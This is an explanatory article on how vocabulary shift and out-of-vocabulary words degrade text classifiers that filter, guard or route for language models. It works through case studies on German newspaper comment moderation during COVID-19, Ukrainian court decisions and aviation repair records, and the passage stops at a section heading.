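# Vocabulary shift between a text classifier's training data and its deployment data, and what it does to language model pipelines

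## What a text classifier does with a word it has never seen

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam, or insult and no insult. It learns to do so from examples that people have labelled. Many classifiers are now used alongside a language model, a system that generates text. The classifier may select the language model's training documents, check its inputs and outputs, or choose which of several language models will reply. In each case the classifier is upstream, and the language model is the downstream generator that depends on its decision.

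A classifier's labelled examples come from a particular time and place, but language keeps changing. People coin slang, companies name products, and a new disease can fill newspaper comment sections within weeks, as COVID-19 did. Vocabulary shift is a difference in the words that occur, or in how often they occur, between the text a classifier was trained on and the text it processes in use. The simplest case is an out-of-vocabulary (OOV) word, which is missing from the fixed list of words or word pieces that the model can represent. Developers set this list, called the model's vocabulary, before or during training.

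When a text classifier receives a word that is not in its vocabulary, it usually returns a category and a probability in the normal format, without stopping or printing a warning. The answer may be wrong, and a language model later in the pipeline cannot distinguish this silent failure from a correct result.

### From words to numbers

Before a classifier can process text, an encoding step must turn it into numbers, and what happens to a new word depends mostly on how that step works. It can drop the word, replace it with a single symbol shared by all unknown words, break it into fragments, or keep it whole but represent it with numbers that training never made meaningful for the task.

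A classifier that represents text as a table of word counts drops any word it did not see in training. *Feature extraction*, a guide for users of the Python library scikit-learn, gives an example with four short sentences that contain nine distinct words between them. Each sentence becomes a row of nine counts, one per word. The new sentence "Something completely new." becomes a row of nine zeros, the same as an empty string, because the encoder skips any word without a column. Skipping unknown words without raising an error is a design choice. A scikit-learn encoder for columns of categories, such as city names, raises an error by default when it meets a category that was absent from training. That default would be nearly unusable for free text, since a large share of new documents contain at least one new word.

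Other designs reserve a token for unknown words. The *StringLookup layer* in Keras, another common library, gives each word in its vocabulary a number and by default assigns all other words one shared number, the unknown token, usually written [UNK]. If a developer removes that shared number, an unseen word causes an error. If the vocabulary has a size limit, the layer keeps only the most frequent words, so rare words in the training data also become [UNK] and the classifier learns roughly what rare words imply on average. Without a limit, [UNK] may never occur in training, in which case the classifier's weights for it keep their initial values.

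Merging also happens with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, chosen so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Developers often download a finished table of embeddings, such as GloVe, and freeze it so that training the classifier doesn't change it. Keras' tutorial *Using pre-trained word embeddings* reserves one index for OOV words, and code on the Keras blog fills the whole table with zeros before copying in the vectors it can find. According to a comment in CoCalc's *pretrained word embeddings*, a copy of the tutorial's notebook, the all-zero vector stands for words missing from GloVe, for OOV words and for padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. The classifier therefore receives the same vector for a new slur, a typing error and padding. If it adds up the vectors in a text, the unknown words contribute nothing. If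 it averages the vectors and counts the unknown words, they also reduce the contribution of every other word.

Most newer models use a tokenizer that cuts text into pieces smaller than words. WordPiece, which Google developed for its language model BERT, takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, cuts there, and repeats this on the remainder. It keeps separate entries for pieces that begin a word and pieces that continue one. *WordPiece tokenization*, part of a Hugging Face course, builds a toy vocabulary from "hug", "pug", "pun", "bun" and "hugs". "Bugs" is new to this vocabulary and is split into "b", "u" and "gs". For "bum", the tokenizer finds "b" and "u", but the vocabulary has no "m" that continues a word, so it discards both pieces and returns the unknown token for the whole word. Under the formal definition in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020),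 a word resolves to the unknown token if any remainder of it does. One unfamiliar character at the end of a familiar word can therefore replace the whole word with the unknown token.

Byte-level tokenizers close that gap. Computers store every character as one or more bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values. A tokenizer with all 256 in its vocabulary can spell out any string, so it never needs an unknown token. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, the vocabulary of the language model GPT-2 has 50,257 entries: the 256 bytes, 50,000 longer pieces built by merging pieces that often appear next to each other, and one marker for the end of a text. The tokenizer splits any word without its own entry into smaller pieces, in the worst case single bytes.

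Splitting an unseen word into pieces can help. If "annoyingly" becomes "annoying" and "ly", the first piece carries most of the meaning. But a piece can also be ambiguous, because many words share it. *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025) compared Arabic and English systems that find names in text, and represented each word by its first piece. This reduced the 23,623 distinct words in the English training set to 11,243 distinct units, a fall of 52%, compared with only 21% in Arabic. A model that reads all the pieces in order can tell the words apart again, but it still has to learn what each sequence means for the task, and the training data contains no examples of a new word.

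The last outcome, a word that is represented but unlearned, is the easiest to overlook. It occurs with feature hashing, where the encoder keeps no word list and instead computes a column number from each word's spelling with a fixed formula, the hash function. Every possible word therefore gets a column, whether or not it occurred in training. A new word usually gets a column that no training word used, where a simple linear model has a weight of zero. Sometimes it shares a column with an unrelated training word and gets that word's weight. By default, scikit-learn uses 2^20 columns, about a million, and its guide puts the vocabulary of 10,000 short texts at around 100,000 words. That many words would fill about 9% of the columns, so roughly one new word in eleven would get an unrelated word's weight. The formula also assigns each word a plus or minus sign so that collisions tend to cancel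 out over many words, which means the new word may get that weight with its sign reversed.

In *TextCat outcome depends on words that are not in the vocabulary*, an undated forum thread, Bart, a user of the spaCy library, reports that changing only the company name in one sentence changed the predicted category, even when the names were nonsense words that had never appeared in the training data. The maintainer explained that spaCy computes a vector for any word from hashes and from features of its spelling, such as its first character and its suffix. He advised against deleting unknown words because the model also uses the context around each word. The thread reports no counts, so it doesn't show how often the category changes.

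A classifier may also not have learned a word even though a large pretrained model has an entry for it, because the labelled examples never contained the word or used it only in an older sense. This is the mildest case, since the word's pretrained vector may lie close to the vectors of words in the examples. The classifier then gets the new word right, but this isn't reliable.

### One new insult

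A classifier can flag insulting comments by logistic regression over word counts. It adds up one weight for each word in the comment, adds a constant called the intercept, and converts the total z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In this example, the intercept is −1.5, a known insult has a weight of +2.5, and all other words in the comment have a weight of zero.

With the known insult, z is 1.0 and the probability is 0.73, which is above a cut-off of 0.5, so the classifier flags the comment. If somebody writes the same comment with an insult coined last month, the count table drops the word, z falls to −1.5, and the probability is 0.18, so the classifier doesn't flag it. The code runs without error, and 0.18 is an ordinary output that the same comment would also get with no insult in it.

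The classifier is also more confident in its mistake (82% for "no insult") than it was in its correct answer (73% for "insult"). If the operator sends every comment classified with less than 80% confidence to a human moderator, the moderator will see the old insult, which the classifier had already caught, but not the new one.

The other encodings change the probability but do not reliably correct it. If rare words in the training data were slightly associated with insults, so that the unknown token has a weight of +0.3, the probability is 0.23. Under hashing, a collision with the known insult would restore the probability to 0.73, but the same collision with the sign reversed would lower it to 0.02. A harmless new word can also collide with the insult and cause a false alarm.

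Dropping a word can also change the values of the words that remain. Many classifiers replace raw counts with TF-IDF values, which multiply each word's count by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer documents. The encoder then usually divides the row by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared values, to make long and short texts comparable. In a comment with three terms that have equal TF-IDF values, each term ends up with 1/√3, or 0.58. If one is OOV, the encoder drops it before computing the length, and the other two rise by 22% to 1/√2, or 0.71. A friendly word with a negative weight therefore lowers the score more when it appears with an unknown insult than with a known one.

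### Counting the unknown words

The usual measure of the problem is the OOV rate, which has two versions that can differ enormously. One counts every occurrence of a word. Linguists call these occurrences tokens, a term also used for the pieces a tokenizer produces. *PreCo* (2018), which describes a dataset of texts with a preschool vocabulary, uses this version and defines it as the number of running words missing from the training vocabulary, divided by the number of all running words. The other version counts each distinct word, or type, once.

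Suppose a classifier's vocabulary contains every word in "the dog saw the cat and the cat saw the zorb" except "zorb". The sentence has eleven words (tokens), six of them distinct (types), so the out-of-vocabulary (OOV) rate is 9% over tokens and 17% over types. The type rate is higher because repeats of common words such as "the" add only to the token count, while unknown words tend to occur once. *Corpus Statistics in Text Classification of Online Data* (2018) notes that most OOV words occur only once or twice in a collection, and that such words are more frequent in online forums and social networks than in edited news.

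In real data, the share of distinct words that are out of vocabulary (OOV) can be much larger than the share of tokens that are. *On Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Automated Log Parsing* (2026) limited the vocabulary for machine-generated logs to 15,000 words. In one dataset of 34 million tokens, 4.2% of the tokens were OOV, but 1,302,427 of the 1,317,427 distinct words were, or almost 99%.

The token rate is more relevant to a deployed classifier, because each occurrence of an unseen word can cause an error. *Designing Statistical Language Learners* gives the example of a method that handles 90% of types correctly but is right only 20% of the time, because the other 10% of types make up 80% of the tokens. A new word that becomes common has a similar effect. If "zorb" replaces "cat" in the sentence above, the token rate rises sharply to 27%, while the type rate rises only slightly, to 20%.

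A high type rate does not by itself indicate a problem, either. In the two standard datasets that Younes examined, 38.9% of the distinct words in the English test set and 38.2% in the Arabic one were missing from the training set, yet systems routinely do well on both. The change from a normal level is what matters. *Robust Generalization Strategies for Morpheme Glossing in an Endangered Language Documentation Context* (2023) measured such a change in glossing, the task of labeling each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical role. When the test texts came from different genres than the training texts, the share of unknown tokens rose from 4.3% to 9.6%, and the error rate rose from 15.4% to 24.9%.

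Errors on unknown tokens account for only about a third of that increase, 3.2 of the 9.5 percentage points. The error rate on known tokens also rose, from 12.9% to 20.8% by the paper's counts. Known words in unfamiliar contexts added more errors in total than new words did, and an OOV rate does not measure that effect.

The OOV rate also stops being informative once the encoding can represent any string. Splitting the same logs into single characters brought their OOV rate to zero with only 79 distinct symbols, but made the sequences more than three times as long. A byte-level tokenizer has an OOV rate of zero on any text because its vocabulary includes every possible byte.

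### Which kind of shift a new word causes

Statisticians describe changes between training and deployment by asking which part of the data moved. Write X for the input, here the text, and Y for the label it deserves. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the standard definitions, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, applies the same three categories to large pretrained models:

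- Covariate shift: the distribution of inputs P(X) changes, while P(Y|X), the chance that a given text deserves a given label, stays the same.
- Label shift: the proportions of the classes P(Y) change, while the texts within each class, P(X|Y), stay as they were.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) itself changes, so that the same text now deserves a different label.

A newly coined insult seems to be a covariate shift, because the comment would have been an insult last year too, had anyone written it. An old word with a new meaning is a concept shift. In a label shift, only the proportions of the classes change, as when a quarrel doubles the share of insulting comments but people keep using the same insults. A new word cannot be a pure label shift, because it changes the wording within a class, though the event that introduced the word may well change the proportions too.

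The standard remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the deployment data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) states the condition that every input that can occur in deployment must have had at least some minimum probability in training. A word coined after the training data was collected had zero probability, so there are no examples of it to weight.

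Dropping an unknown word can also cause a concept shift in the encoded data, where the same input now deserves a different label even though no comment's meaning has changed. Suppose the comment classifier's 0.18 was accurate, so that 18 of 100 comments without a known insult were insulting for other reasons. Then 100 comments with the new insult arrive, all of them insulting. The encoder drops the word, so these comments get the same encoding as the first 100. Of the 200 comments with this encoding, 118 are now insulting, or 59%, but the classifier still outputs 0.18.

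Johansson and colleagues show that covariate shift in the input carries over to the encoding in general only if the encoding is invertible, meaning that the original input can be recovered from it. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proved a more exact version: covariate shift persists after the input is reduced if and only if the reduced input keeps all the information about the label that the full input contains. His theorem assumes that nothing in deployment was impossible in training, so it covers rare words that become common but not brand new words. Label shift, by contrast, persists under any such reduction. A byte-level tokenizer has the advantage of being invertible, unlike a word-count table, although later layers of the model can still discard the information.

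The lost information may leave no trace in the encoded data. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) constructs a case with several input features, where only the first feature shifts and it alone determines the label. An encoding that keeps only the second feature has the same distribution before and after the shift, so a test on the encoded inputs would find no change. This limits statistical detection based on the classifier's own numbers.

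### Where the classifier stands

How much harm a wrong decision does depends on what the language model gets from the classifier, and there are three common positions.

Unfamiliar words can first cause errors before the language model is trained. Developers collect far more text than they want to train on, so they use a quality filter to score each document and keep those above a threshold. If the filter learned what good text looks like from older or more formal writing, it can give a document a low score just because it is full of new terms. The language model is then not trained on that document. This error is hard to notice because the missing document can't be inspected, and hard to undo because the gap stays in the model until someone retrains it on other data.

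A guard model checks the user's request before the language model receives it, or the answer before the user does, and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. The comment classifier from the 0.18 example could serve as a crude guard. When a new slang term for a drug or a weapon adds nothing to the guard's score, the request goes through and the language model handles it as already checked. The guard can also make the opposite error and block a request because a harmless new word resembles a forbidden one, but the user at least sees that refusal.

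A router decides which of several language models will answer a request, typically a small, cheap one for easy requests and a large, expensive one for hard ones. A new technical term can be the only sign that a question is difficult. If the router drops that term, a specialist's question resembles small talk and goes to the small model. The user receives a fluent answer that is worse than the one the large model would have given, and has no better answer to compare it with because the large model never ran.

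## German newspaper comments before and during the COVID-19 pandemic

In early 2020 the subject of newspaper comments changed within weeks, and classifiers trained on comments from 2019 began to receive many words that were not in their training data. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured how much worse such classifiers became. They used 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had checked every comment before publication and rejected 16,850 of them (6.6%), and the classifiers had to predict these decisions. The study is a well-documented historical case of an encoding that drops words entirely, though it involves no language model.

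Justen and colleagues removed very common words, reduced the others to their base forms, and kept the 3,000 most frequent words and two-word sequences as TF-IDF features. Words outside this list had no feature and were dropped. The team also discarded accepted comments at random until the two classes were the same size, which left about 33,700 comments. They then chose the classifiers with auto-sklearn, a program that searches through 15 types of classifier and many settings and combines the best performers, so a poor result is unlikely to come from one bad choice of model.

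### One set of test comments, two training periods

Developers usually test a classifier on a random part of their labelled data. The training and test comments then come from the same months, so most of the new words in the test comments also appear in the training comments. A time-ordered split, which uses earlier text for training and later text for testing, is closer to deployment. But a classifier may score lower on a time-ordered split only because the later text is harder to classify.

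Justen and colleagues tested two classifiers on the same comments, all from November 2019 to June 2020. One classifier was trained on comments written before that period. The other, the control, was trained on the same number of comments drawn at random from all 20 months, excluding the test comments. Apart from chance, only the dates of the training comments can explain a difference between the two scores.

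The classifier with the older training data reached an F1 score of 0.590, and the control reached 0.632. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged comments that really were abusive) and recall (the share of abusive comments that the classifier flagged). The overall difference is modest, but it averages over months that look very different:

| Test month | F1, older training data | F1, control | Gap in F1 | Recall, older training data | Recall, control |
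|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 | 0.661 | 0.693 |
| Dec. 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| Jan. 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 | 0.655 | 0.659 |
| Feb. 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 | 0.622 | 0.651 |
| Mar. 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 | 0.603 | 0.677 |
| Apr. 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 | 0.603 | 0.648 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 | 0.613 | 0.665 |
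| Jun. 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 | 0.605 | 0.666 |

The gap averages about 0.04 up to February and about 0.10 from March on. Justen and colleagues describe it as growing while the training data ages, but the monthly figures look more like a jump.

The study reports no error margins, and the test set was probably small. Comments from the test period made up 32.7% of the control's training data. If the random draw was even, only about 3,600 comments were left for testing, or about 450 a month. January's gap of 0.010 could easily be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain four months in a row with a gap near 0.1.

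Recall matters most to a newspaper that uses such a classifier as a first filter. *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* (Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which moderators check the comments the classifier flags and the system publishes the rest directly. A missed insult therefore goes online, and because no moderator looks at it, it doesn't become a labelled example for the next round of training.

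The figures in the table must be averages over the accepted and the rejected comments, though, so recall is not simply the share of abusive comments caught. In nearly every month the F1 score is lower than both precision and recall, which is impossible for a single class. If both classes count equally, a coin toss would get a recall of 0.5. On that assumption, the classifier trained on the older data had a recall only 0.103 above chance in March, compared with 0.177 for the control.

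### How much the missing words explain

Justen and colleagues attribute the drop in early 2020 to new vocabulary and new kinds of abuse, and they list the most frequent words that first appeared in the test period. "Corona" occurs 123 times in January and February 2020, 3,019 times in March and April, and 2,426 times in May and June. In March and April the list also includes "coronavirus" (611 times), "covid" (380), "maskenpflicht" (mask mandate, 229), and "hamsterkauf" (panic buying, 149).

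The timing fits, but almost none of these words is an insult, so losing them doesn't remove the offence from a comment as losing a newly coined insult does. The list does contain a few such insults, including "nazisau" (Nazi pig), which occurs 51 times in January and February, before the gap jumped. The pandemic words mostly name a subject, and they would matter if readers used them to express something the moderators rejected, or if they changed the meaning of familiar words nearby. Both are plausible, but word counts can't show whether either happened.

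The control classifier's decline is also hard to explain by vocabulary alone. Its training data included pandemic comments, yet its F1 score fell by 0.121 between November and June, two thirds of the other classifier's 0.182 drop. Justen and colleagues suggest that the control still had too much old data, since two thirds of its training comments came from before the test period.

A change in class proportions probably contributed as well. The team balanced accepted and rejected comments over the whole 20 months, but individual months could still be unbalanced, and the published scores imply that some were. In June 2020, the control's average precision (0.635) was lower than its average recall (0.666), which can't happen if the two classes are equally common and the classifier does better than chance.

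This affects how to read the F1 scores, because F1 changes with the class proportions even if a classifier separates the classes as well as before. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake news collection, warns against comparing F1 across test sets for this reason. Recall averaged equally over the two classes avoids the problem because it is calculated within each class before averaging. On that measure, the March gap is 0.074 instead of 0.117, and the control's decline from November to June is only 0.027. The older training data therefore reduced accuracy, but by less than the F1 scores suggest.

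In *TARDIS*, Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025) isolated vocabulary shift by resampling later test texts until their label proportions matched those of the training year. The German study does not control for label proportions in this way for each month.

The moderators' standards may have changed too. *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) reports that a Greek sports site occasionally told its moderators to be stricter, for example during violent events. There is no evidence that the German newspaper did this in 2020. If it did, the control would have had an advantage unrelated to vocabulary, because about a third of its training labels would reflect the newer standard. The design isolates the effect of the training data's date, but it cannot separate the effects of vocabulary, topics and standards, which all change with the date.

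Some of the moderators' decisions don't depend on a comment's wording. Assenmacher and colleagues studied comments from the same months in the *Rheinische Post*, which is probably the same newspaper, since the two teams overlap. Its moderators often knew which accounts to watch, and their reasons for rejecting comments included advertising and complaints about moderation. A German version of BERT predicted their decisions much less well than it predicted the majority votes of five paid annotators. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random rejected comment above a random accepted one, was 0.791 for the moderators and 0.914 for the annotators. The low scores in the German study are therefore partly due to the labels.

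Justen and colleagues don't say whether they chose the 3,000 features from the training comments alone or from the whole collection. If they used only the training comments, the encoder dropped "corona". If they used the whole collection, "corona" had a column, but the column contained only zeros during training, so the classifier learned nothing about the word. In that case, if the encoder scaled each comment's vector to a standard length, the presence of "corona" would also have shrunk the values of the known words in the same comment. The classifier couldn't use "corona" in either case, but only the first is a clear example of dropping.

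Deleting the new words from the test comments and scoring the control again would settle much of this. The test would take fairly little work, but Justen and colleagues did not run it. If the control's result fell to the level of the other classifier, the new words would account for the gap. If it hardly changed, the cause would lie in the context or the standards.

### Forwards and backwards in time

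In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues split the 20 months into five consecutive four-month blocks of 5,007 comments each. They trained a classifier on each block and tested it on the other four. To test each classifier on its own block as well, they held back a random fifth of that block's comments from training.

Classifiers lost up to 0.31 in F1 when tested on blocks later than their training data, but little or nothing when tested on earlier ones. Justen and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to news reports building on older stories, which makes vocabulary accumulate, so recent comments still contain most of the older words. A classifier trained on comments from 2020 would then have seen most of the words used in 2019, but one trained on comments from 2019 would not have seen the words that were new in 2020.

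They also compared the word rankings of the blocks and found that blocks further apart in time were less similar. This supports a link between language change and lower scores, but it can't explain the asymmetry, because the similarity of two blocks is the same in both directions.

Another possible explanation is that the last block, March to June 2020, was harder to classify. Four of the ten pairs that go forwards in time end in that block, while none of the ten backward pairs do. This would make forward scores lower even if vocabulary never accumulated.

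For *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, a preprint about Ukrainian court decisions, Ovcharov (2026) trained versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that reads word pieces, to predict whether a court granted a claim fully, partly or not at all. The base version, trained on decisions from 2008 to 2013, scored 67.2 (out of 100) on that period and 46.9 on decisions from 2022 to 2026, after Russia's full-scale invasion, a loss of 20.3 points. When trained on the later period, it scored 60.3 on that period and 69.3 on the older decisions, a gain of 9.0. Ovcharov's explanation, which resembles the one for German news, is that new laws add to the language of the courts, but courts still apply the old ones.

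But the decisions from 2022 to 2026 were also the hardest for this model, whichever period its training data came from. Comparing models on the same test decisions removes that effect. Training on text from the other period instead of the same period lowers the score by 13.4 points on the later decisions and raises it by 2.1 points on the older ones. The difference between the two directions shrinks from 29.3 points to 15.5, so about half of it came from the difficulty of the later text.

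The effect is even larger for a TF-IDF classifier on the same courts. Ovcharov's companion paper, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), reports a loss of 27.9 points forwards and 7.0 backwards. The forward figure compares scores on two test sets, whereas the backward figure compares two classifiers on one test set. When measured on the same test decisions, the forward loss is 10.7 points, and most of the asymmetry disappears. The German study doesn't give enough detail to make the same correction, so its figure of 0.31 probably overstates the loss from outdated training data alone.

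In other collections, the asymmetry is absent or reversed. In *ParsHate* (2026), a model trained on recent Persian hate speech scored above 88 on text from 2020 to 2022 but only in the mid-50s to mid-60s on text from 2013 to 2015.

In *Building for Tomorrow*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) trained classifiers on single years of text and tested them on every other year, keeping the label proportions constant. In a collection of tweets about gender equality from 2014 to 2019, BERT's performance fell by more than 15% on tweets five years older than its training data and by more than 10% on tweets five years newer. About 60% of the distinct words in their two Twitter collections appeared in only one year. Words that disappear so quickly don't accumulate, so a classifier trained on recent tweets can't learn the older ones. The memory explanation may hold for newspapers and courts, but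 not for all text.

### Whether word pieces prevent the loss

A subword tokenizer would not have dropped "maskenpflicht". It could have split the word into pieces such as "masken" and "pflicht" (duty), both old German words. A model like BERT, which takes such pieces as input and was trained on a large amount of general text, seems likely to lose less accuracy over time than a classifier that uses word counts.

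The first evidence on abusive language is mixed. Justen and colleagues cite a 2020 Italian study in which Florio and colleagues trained two classifiers on 4,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on each month from September 2018 to February 2019. Within those six months, an Italian BERT lost 0.227 in F1 and a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, lost 0.284. BERT did somewhat better, but 0.227 would still be too large a loss for most moderation systems.

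*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared random and time-ordered splits on five collections in four languages, with the same label proportions in both. On English tweets from 33 months, logistic regression over word counts lost 16.0 points of F1 on the time-ordered split, and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, lost 16.9. On Italian tweets, BERT lost 9.7 points and logistic regression 3.7. On Chinese posts, BERT lost 0.7 and logistic regression 4.5. The test texts differed between the two kinds of split, so some of these losses may again reflect harder text. Still, BERT and RoBERTa did not lose less than logistic regression on every collection, which suggests that word pieces do not solve the problem.

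Alkhalifa and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using three collections: the tweets about gender equality, general tweets labelled as positive or negative, and Amazon book reviews from 2000 to 2018. Their models ranged from word counts through fixed word vectors to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The models that represent words in context scored higher overall, and their scores fell less than those of fixed word vectors when tested on older text. Still, all the models' performance curves had much the same shape, and the choice of collection mattered more than the choice of model. They conclude that splitting words into pieces is not enough when training and test text share few words.

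They also measured how strongly performance was related to vocabulary overlap. For each pair of years, they divided the number of distinct test words that occurred in the training text by the number that didn't. The correlation between this ratio and the score of their best type of model was between 0.49 and 0.58 in the three collections, which means the ratio accounts for about a quarter to a third of the variation in score. Vocabulary overlap is therefore a factor even for models that can represent every word, but most of the variation has other sources.

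Word pieces showed no advantage in the Ukrainian results either. On the decisions from 2022 to 2026, training on pre-war text instead of text from the same period lowered the score by 10.7 points for the TF-IDF classifier, 13.4 for the base version of XLM-RoBERTa and 18.1 for the large version. The TF-IDF classifier also scored higher in every period. Ovcharov blames the tokenizer, which splits Ukrainian legal terms into three to five pieces, so less of a document fits into the model's input and the model has to reassemble each term's meaning.

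A time-ordered split shows a loss only where the language that matters for the task has changed. *HALTT* (2026), a paper on the history of hateful vocabulary, sums up earlier research as consistently finding sharp drops on text from distant periods, which is too strong for text classifiers in general. On the Amazon reviews, models often did at least as well on later years as on the year of their training data, and the vocabulary of those reviews shrank over time. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) found a similar result for newspaper articles about economic policy. Models trained on articles up to 2005 did about as well on articles from 2006 to 2012, years that include a financial crisis, as models trained and tested on random draws from the full period.

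Nobody seems to have repeated the German experiment with a subword model, and the public data make it difficult. Assenmacher and colleagues released 85,000 comments from the *Rheinische Post*, but without dates. Fraxanet, Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *A Decade of News Forum Interactions*, released data on 75 million comments to the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* from 2013 to 2022. Those years include the pandemic, but the release replaces the text with vectors to protect the commenters, so nobody outside the team can count new words. *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (2025) uses an older collection from the same newspaper, with text, dates and moderation decisions for a million comments. Researchers could rerun the time-ordered test on it with a current model, but the collection dates from 2017 at the latest, so it could show only the effect of ordinary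 vocabulary change, not of the pandemic.

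## Aircraft repair records and words missing from the embedding table

Repair workshops use part numbers and shorthand that may be decades old but can still be missing from a classifier's vocabulary, because they rarely appear in the encyclopedias and newspapers typically used to train general embedding tables. According to *Plant Memory* (2026), Brundage and colleagues attributed the failures of general-purpose language tools on maintenance text to vocabulary, brevity and unstated context. *The record is part of the task* (Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of an accuracy gap on such text came from missing words alone.

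The study used 5,792 repair events from GE Aerospace, all for one family of aircraft electronics, and held out 1,159 of them for testing. Each event has three texts: the customer's description of the fault, the technician's report after diagnosis, and a description of the repair. The classifier predicts which parts the workshop replaced: the processor assembly (43.0% of events), the processor and the key panel (34.7%), no parts (15.7%), or the key panel alone (6.7%). The labels come from records of the parts issued for each repair, so they don't depend on anyone's reading of the texts, but they are correct only if the workshop replaced the right parts. GE Aerospace funded the study and employs two of its four authors. The repair data are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat this part of the work.

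### Two tables for the same records

The main classifier is a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word in both directions. It takes each word's vector from a frozen embedding table, and the team compared two tables. GloVe was built from six billion words of general text, and Avi2Vec from aviation manuals, standards and other documentation, together with a copy of Wikipedia. With either table, all missing words share one fallback vector.

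The original GloVe tables are also old, dating from 2014. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) replaced them with tables that contain more recent words and work better for finding names in recent news. A newer general table would help a classifier with "covid", but probably not with a workshop's part numbers.

Suppose a technician writes "replaced PN4471 and retested" after changing a processor and "replaced PN4480 and retested" after changing a key panel, and GloVe contains neither of these invented part numbers. For both records, the classifier receives the vector for "replaced", the fallback vector, and the vectors for "and" and "retested". This is called a collision. Because the inputs are identical, training cannot make the classifier give them different answers, and it can do no better than choose the more common class. If such collisions mixed the two classes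 in the proportions of the whole dataset, this choice would be right 87% of the time and would miss every key panel. The study scores classifiers by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of the four classes, so failing on a rare class lowers the score as much as failing on a common one.

Two real records give the classifier the same input only if their known words match and their unknown words are in the same positions. Most records with an unknown word will still differ somewhere, and the classifier can often predict the correct label from the known words.

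With GloVe, 65.9% of the repair-action records in the test set contained at least one unknown word, compared with 13.9% with Avi2Vec. The number of unknown tokens fell less sharply, by 51.9%, so the words that Avi2Vec lacks seem to be concentrated in a few records.

The 65.9% conflicts with another of the study's counts. Words that Avi2Vec covers and GloVe lacks occur in 874 of the 1,159 test records, so at least 75.4% of those records must contain a word unknown to GloVe. The two figures may come from different versions of the data. By either figure, most records contain at least one word for which GloVe has no vector.

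### Hiding 75 words

To find out how much these missing words mattered, Ihshaish and colleagues hid them from the classifier that knew them:

1. They trained one BiLSTM with Avi2Vec and one with GloVe on the repair-action texts, and repeated each training three times. The average scores were 0.910 and 0.861, a gap of 0.049.
2. They listed the words in the repair records that Avi2Vec covers and GloVe doesn't. There were 75.
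3. They masked these words in the test records, so that the finished Avi2Vec classifier had to treat them as unknown. Its average score fell to 0.882.
4. They split the gap at that value. The 75 words account for 0.910 − 0.882 = 0.028, and other causes for 0.882 − 0.861 = 0.021.

As expected, masking the same words left the GloVe classifier's score unchanged, because it never had vectors for them. A record containing one of these words and its masked copy are therefore the same input under GloVe, but different inputs under Avi2Vec.

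The remaining 0.021 includes the effect of any words that only GloVe covers and of differences in how the two tables represent the words they share. "Card", for example, may be closer to circuit boards in Avi2Vec and to playing cards in GloVe. Avi2Vec also has longer vectors, with 300 numbers per word instead of 200, but this probably explains little, because GloVe scored 0.912 with 300 numbers and 0.915 with 200 in the team's earlier cross-validation.

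The calculation subtracts the masked score once and adds it back once, so the two parts add up to 0.049 whatever that score is. Their sum is therefore not evidence that the split is right.

Masking words measures how much a trained classifier relies on them. It doesn't measure how much worse the classifier would have been if trained without them, because it could then have learned to use other words in the same record. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that removing inputs lowered accuracy far more without retraining than with it. Without retraining, part of the drop can come from the altered inputs being unlike the training data. The Avi2Vec classifier was trained on some records containing the fallback vector, but masking raised the share of test records containing it from about one in seven to at least three in four. The 0.028 is therefore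 more likely to overstate than understate how much the classifier gained from having the 75 words.

Chance also has a large effect. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, warn that when tests remove words from a trained model's input, the model's random initialization can influence the result. In the GE study, the part of the gap attributed to the 75 words ranged from 0.005 to 0.042 across the three training runs. Based on the individual classifiers' scores, 0.005 is at most 14% of the gap between any two of them, and 0.042 is at least 61%. The average of 57% is therefore a rough estimate.

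*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes one way to make altered inputs less strange: replacing a feature with a value that is plausible given the rest of the input. For repair records, that could mean substituting another part number. But this would test how the classifier handles a wrong word, whereas GloVe has no vector for the word at all. Retraining the Avi2Vec classifier with the 75 words also masked in the training records would be a more direct test.

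The team did retrain with a different set of words masked, a hand-picked list of terms that state the outcome of a repair. Masking them in both training and test records lowered the Avi2Vec classifier's score by 0.038 and the GloVe classifier's by 0.013, which narrowed the gap from 0.049 to 0.024. About half of Avi2Vec's advantage therefore depended on these terms, whether or not GloVe had vectors for them.

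### Other evidence on the missing words

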